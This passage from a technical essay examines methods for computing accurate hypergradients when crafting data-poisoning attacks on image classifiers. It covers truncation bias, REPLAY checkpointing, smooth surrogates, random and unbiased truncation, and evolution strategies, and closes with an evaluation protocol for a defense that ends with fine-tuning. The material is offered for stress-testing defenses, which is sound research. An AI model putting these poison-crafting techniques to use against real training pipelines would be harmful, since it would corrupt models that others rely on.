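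Merin instead measured the relative size of the part that truncation drops, $\|h-h_K\|/\|h\|$, in language models that loop through the same layers. One full backward pass gives this value for every $K$, because each step's contribution can be recorded separately. The same method works unchanged for backward truncation in poisoning. But the measure counts harmless shrinkage of the hypergradient as error. In the two-weight example, the two-step hypergradient has a 91% error by this measure, yet following it achieves 71% of the best gain.

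Look-ahead truncation takes more work to check because it has a different objective. The evaluator has to average the short hypergradients over the same checkpoints that the attack uses and compare the result with full hypergradients averaged over several training runs.

These measurements don't transfer easily. Merin found that the lost share fell by 0.07 to 0.22 within 300 steps of fine-tuning on three of four models, and that changing the text could move it by up to 0.12. Extrapolating from an average decay rate was also unreliable. In one model with 64 loops, the fitted rate implied that keeping the last 8 would lose 46% of the gradient, but the measured loss was 24%. *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias* (2019) bounds the bias by assuming that gradients decay quickly beyond some number of steps, so an evaluator would first have to check that they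 do in the victim's training.

Merin also could not show that the lost gradient predicted how much truncated training weakens an attack any better than simple rules that need no measurement, although the test was small. A large angle between the short-horizon and long-horizon gradients is a reason to try a longer horizon, but an evaluator has to train victim models to find out whether it helps.

### Differentiating through the whole run

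The most complete remedy is to differentiate through all of training. Storage used to be the main obstacle, but Engstrom and colleagues solve this with REPLAY, a form of checkpointing that can work with very few saved states.

For example, with eight states numbered 0 to 7, the program trains once and keeps states 0 and 4. It restarts from 4 and keeps 6, then restarts from 6 to recover 7. After differentiating through the steps at the end, it deletes 7 and 6, goes back to 4 to recover 5, and continues down to 0 in the same way. Every restart must reproduce the original run exactly, with the same batches and the same random changes to the images.

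Here each split cuts a stretch of training in two. With $b$ pieces per split, REPLAY holds at most about $b\log_b T$ states and trains $1+\log_b T$ times. For 80,000 steps, that gives the following choices:

| Pieces per split | Levels of splitting | States held, at most | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 34 | 18 |
| 17 | 4 | 68 | 5 |
| 44 | 3 | 132 | 4 |
| 283 | 2 | 566 | 3 |

For a network whose weights take 1 gigabyte, the method in the third row needs 132 gigabytes of storage instead of 80 terabytes, not counting the optimizer's own memory, and the result is still exact.

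The remaining drawback is computing time. Ilyas and Engstrom report that one such hypergradient takes 3 to 5 times as long as training the network, or 15 minutes on a single A100 GPU for their CIFAR-10 network. At that rate, 60 updates would take 15 hours with one surrogate each, or 15 days with 24 surrogates each. MetaPoison crafts its poisons in about 6 GPU-hours, for victims that train much longer than this network.

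### Why training has to be smooth

Exact hypergradients of ordinary training often turn out to be useless because a gradient describes only the immediate neighborhood of the current poisons. Let $f(p)$ be the adversarial loss after training on poisons $p$, and let $\beta$ limit how fast its gradient changes as $p$ changes. Then a step of size $1/\beta$ against the gradient is sure to lower the loss:

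$$f\Big(p-\tfrac1\beta\nabla f(p)\Big)\;\le\; f(p)-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\,\|\nabla f(p)\|^2 .$$

If a tiny edit to one image can make training end at quite different weights, $\beta$ is very large. The guaranteed step is then too small to be useful, even though the gradient is correct.

Engstrom and colleagues call training "metasmooth" if its result changes steadily as the data changes. Their test takes three training runs and no hypergradients:

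1. Train on the original data.
2. Add a small random pattern to the images and train again.
3. Double the pattern and train a third time.
4. For each weight, compare the change between the first two runs with the change between the last two. Score $+1$ if both have the same sign and $-1$ if they don't, and average the scores, giving more weight to the parameters that moved most.

An average near 1 means that the weights keep moving the same way as the pattern grows. Standard training of a small CIFAR-10 network did poorly on this test. Moving batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network, to before each nonlinear layer was crucial for improving the result, as was scaling down the network's final output. Wider networks also helped. The smoothest versions lost only a little accuracy.

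The evaluator then crafts poisons on a smooth surrogate and tests them on ordinary victims. The poisons can lose some of their effect when transferred, as Engstrom and colleagues found, so a failure on the ordinary victims might come from the change of network. The evaluator can check for this by also testing the poisons on smooth victims.

Ilyas and Engstrom suggest a simpler workaround, training for a few hundred steps first and differentiating only through the steps that follow. This ignores the poisons' influence during the first steps, which are less than 1% of an 80,000-step run but could be a quarter of a 2,000-step one.

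### Random windows cover more steps but don't look further ahead

If full unrolling takes too long, the attacker can differentiate through a window of training steps and change the window's position between updates. Feng and colleagues do this for dataset distillation. For each update, they pick a random stopping point $N$, train a new network for $N$ steps on the current synthetic images, score it, and differentiate through the last $M$ steps. In one experiment, $N$ was at most 120 and $M$ was 40.

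In dataset distillation, differentiating through a randomly placed window of training steps worked better than differentiating through all 120 steps, which produced much less stable gradients. Always placing the window at the end gave worse final accuracy than full unrolling, as did choosing random stopping points without a window. Random placement also gave better results than moving the window steadily forward or backward. *Beyond Random* (Li, Gou et al., 2025) improved on random placement by favoring windows near the start of training early in the distillation and windows near the end later on.

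For a poisoner, random windows would fix two defects of MetaPoison. The simulated network would train on the current poisons from the start, and the windows could cover the whole run. But Feng and colleagues describe the result as a random subsample of the full gradient, which is generous. A poison that the network trains on at step $t$ contributes

$$g_N\,A_N\cdots A_{t+1}\,B_t\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad g_T\,A_T\cdots A_{t+1}\,B_t .$$

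The sum still leaves out the exposure's effects after step $N$, which comes at most $M$ steps after the exposure. In the two-weight example, a 40-step window counts the fast direction 25 times as heavily as the slow one, wherever the window falls. It would also still rate the poison that shifts the weights by $+1$ and $-3$ as effective, even though that poison eventually backfires.

### Removing the bias on average

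Tallec and Ollivier show how to make random truncation unbiased. As the backward pass moves from one step to the step before it, the program stops with probability $c$. If it continues, it multiplies the signal by $1/(1-c)$. The average factor is therefore

$$c\times 0+(1-c)\times\frac{1}{1-c}=1,$$

so the average over many random truncations is the full gradient. Random lengths without this correction still favor short-term effects. In the row of 23 agents, where truncated gradients had the wrong sign, the corrected method converged on every run with an average window of about 16 steps.

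Random truncation makes the gradient estimate noisy. In poisoning, only the loss at the end of training counts, so every backward pass has to start there. With a stopping probability of $c=1/400$ per step, the average window is 400 steps, which is one epoch in MetaPoison's setting. About one in 22,000 backward passes would reach an exposure 4,000 steps before the end, and that pass would multiply the exposure's effect by 22,000. For the first of 80,000 steps, the factor would be about $10^{87}$.

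To limit this, Tallec and Ollivier make stopping less likely the longer a window has lasted. With one of the settings they tested and the same average window, the factors would fall sharply, to roughly 200 and 1 million, but an attacker would still need a huge number of runs to estimate the influence of early exposures. Each run has to train to the end before the backward pass can start, so the method saves memory and backward computation but doesn't reduce the amount of training.

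A different approach avoids the backward pass altogether. Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, train many copies of a network side by side, each with its own small random change to the settings. For poisons it would work like this:

1. Give each copy $i$ a random change $\epsilon_i$ to the poisons and train it for $K$ steps.
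2. Add $\epsilon_i$ to a running total $\xi_i$ of all the changes that this copy has received.
3. Record how much the copy's adversarial loss changed over those $K$ steps, and call this $\ell_i$.
4. Estimate the gradient as the average of $\xi_i\ell_i/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the random changes.
5. Update the poisons, draw new changes, and let every copy continue from where it stopped.

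The running total removes the truncation bias by keeping earlier changes. If a change in the first segment raises the loss only in the tenth, the estimate still includes that delayed effect. The ordinary truncated version misses it because it uses only the latest change. The recorded changes in loss over all segments add up to the final loss minus the starting loss, which is the attacker's real objective.

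Vicol and colleagues nearly matched the exact gradient with 1,000 copies on a version of the row-of-agents problem. The method also smooths irregular objectives by averaging over nearby settings. It needs only loss values, so it can handle non-differentiable defenses.

However, its noise grows with the number of values it adjusts. Vicol and colleagues tuned 29 settings at once in their largest hyperparameter experiment, while 500 CIFAR-10 images have about 1.5 million color values. If the noise grows in proportion, the same precision would take about 50,000 times as many copies. The method looks more practical for an attack with a few dozen adjustable numbers, such as the strengths of several fixed patterns. (Changing the poisons partway through a run also leaves each copy with weights that reflect older poisons, so small updates are safer.)

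Researchers still use persistent evolution strategies to train learned optimizers. *Celo2* (2026) describes the method as useful because it allows an update every $K$ steps instead of one per full run. Huang and colleagues (2026) use it with segments of 50 steps. Unbiased gradients don't make up for the lack of training on late steps, so Huang and colleagues also save the lowest-loss state from each run and start some later runs from it.

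Restarting from late states too often made the gradients noisy and training unstable. Huang and colleagues stabilized training by having the learned optimizer imitate a standard one at first. A poisoner could also save late states, but has no obvious expert to imitate.

### Long segments

A compromise is to keep the look-ahead but make it much longer. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learn how much weight to give each training example so that a model does well on a chosen task. They split training into a few equal segments. At the end of each one, they score the model on the task, differentiate through the whole segment, update the example weights and continue training from the same point. After the last segment, they start again.

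Driss and colleagues use 1, 10 or 20 segments, depending on the experiment. With 10 segments, each update takes a tenth of the training that a full run would need. On a test of science, math and coding preferences, the learned weights lowered the loss by 15% compared with weighting all examples equally. But when they used nearly as many segments as training steps, so that each look-ahead covered only a few steps, performance was significantly worse. They suggest that this may partly explain earlier failures with short horizons.

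That is evidence that a look-ahead of a few steps can be too short, though it comes from a closely related problem in which the goal was to improve a model and the examples themselves didn't change. With 20 segments in MetaPoison's setting, each look-ahead would last 4,000 steps and include about ten exposures to every poison. In the two-weight example, a 4,000-step horizon gives the slow direction 98% as much weight as the fast one. Some bias would remain, because an exposure near the end of a segment has little time to take effect and the score is still computed before training ends.

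For runs of a few thousand steps, full unrolling with REPLAY on a smooth surrogate seems the best choice, since it eliminates truncation bias and researchers have already used it for poisoning. For longer runs, unrolling long segments is a reasonable fallback.

### A protocol for a defense that ends with fine-tuning

Suppose a defense trains a network for 2,000 steps on partly poisoned data and then fine-tunes it for 300 steps on clean images. The attacker knows the procedure but not the starting weights or the exact clean images. An evaluator could proceed as follows.

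The evaluator builds the surrogate using different clean images from the ones the defense will use. The evaluator then runs the smoothness test on all 2,300 steps, since a high learning rate during fine-tuning could make an otherwise smooth run irregular, and adjusts the network until it passes.

**Unroll both phases.** Train for all 2,300 steps, score the attack at the end, and differentiate back to the start. The hypergradient is

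$$\sum_{t=1}^{2000} g_{2300}\,\big(A_{2300}\cdots A_{2001}\big)\,A_{2000}\cdots A_{t+1}\,B_t .$$

The clean steps contain no poisons, so they contribute no $B$ terms. They appear only in the product in parentheses, which shrinks the effects that fine-tuning would erase. Each update should use new starting weights and a new batch order. With 60 updates, crafting would take as long as 180 to 300 ordinary training runs.

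If the full 2,300-step look-ahead is impractical, the evaluator can split the poisoned phase into ten segments of 200 steps. After each segment, the evaluator trains a copy of the network for the 300 clean steps and scores it, while the original continues with the next segment. Each look-ahead then covers only 500 steps. Nobody seems to have tested this for data poisoning, so the evaluator would need to check it against the full version on at least one target.

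An evaluator can vary the horizon by crafting further sets of poisons optimized through 2, 20 and 200 poisoned steps, each followed by the 300 clean steps. The evaluator can also craft a set with the standard two-step attack, using no clean steps but as much computing time as the full unroll. This set shows what a typical evaluation would have found.

An evaluator can train new, unmodified victim networks on each set of poisons, with several targets, and put these networks through the whole defense, scoring them before and after fine-tuning. The evaluator can then run the retraining check on one or two targets, using both the short and the full hypergradients.

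A reader can judge the attack's horizon if the paper reports:

- the number of poisoned and clean steps in the victim's training, with their learning rates
- where each look-ahead starts, what data the surrogate has trained on by then, and how many poisoned and clean steps follow
- the step at which the attacker scores the attack, and how many steps the attacker differentiates through
- how many times the network trains on each poison within the horizon
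- the number of updates and surrogates, and the total computing time
- success rates and average adversarial losses before and after the last stage, for every horizon
- the correlation with retraining and the angle between short and full hypergradients, including bad results.

If attack success is still rising at the longest horizon tested, the defense is probably weaker than measured. If success is flat from 200 steps to the full 2,300 and the full hypergradient predicts the effect of retraining well, a short horizon probably isn't why the attack failed. If the full hypergradient predicts poorly, a flat curve is only weak evidence against short-horizon bias, because the long-horizon attacks may have failed for lack of a usable gradient.
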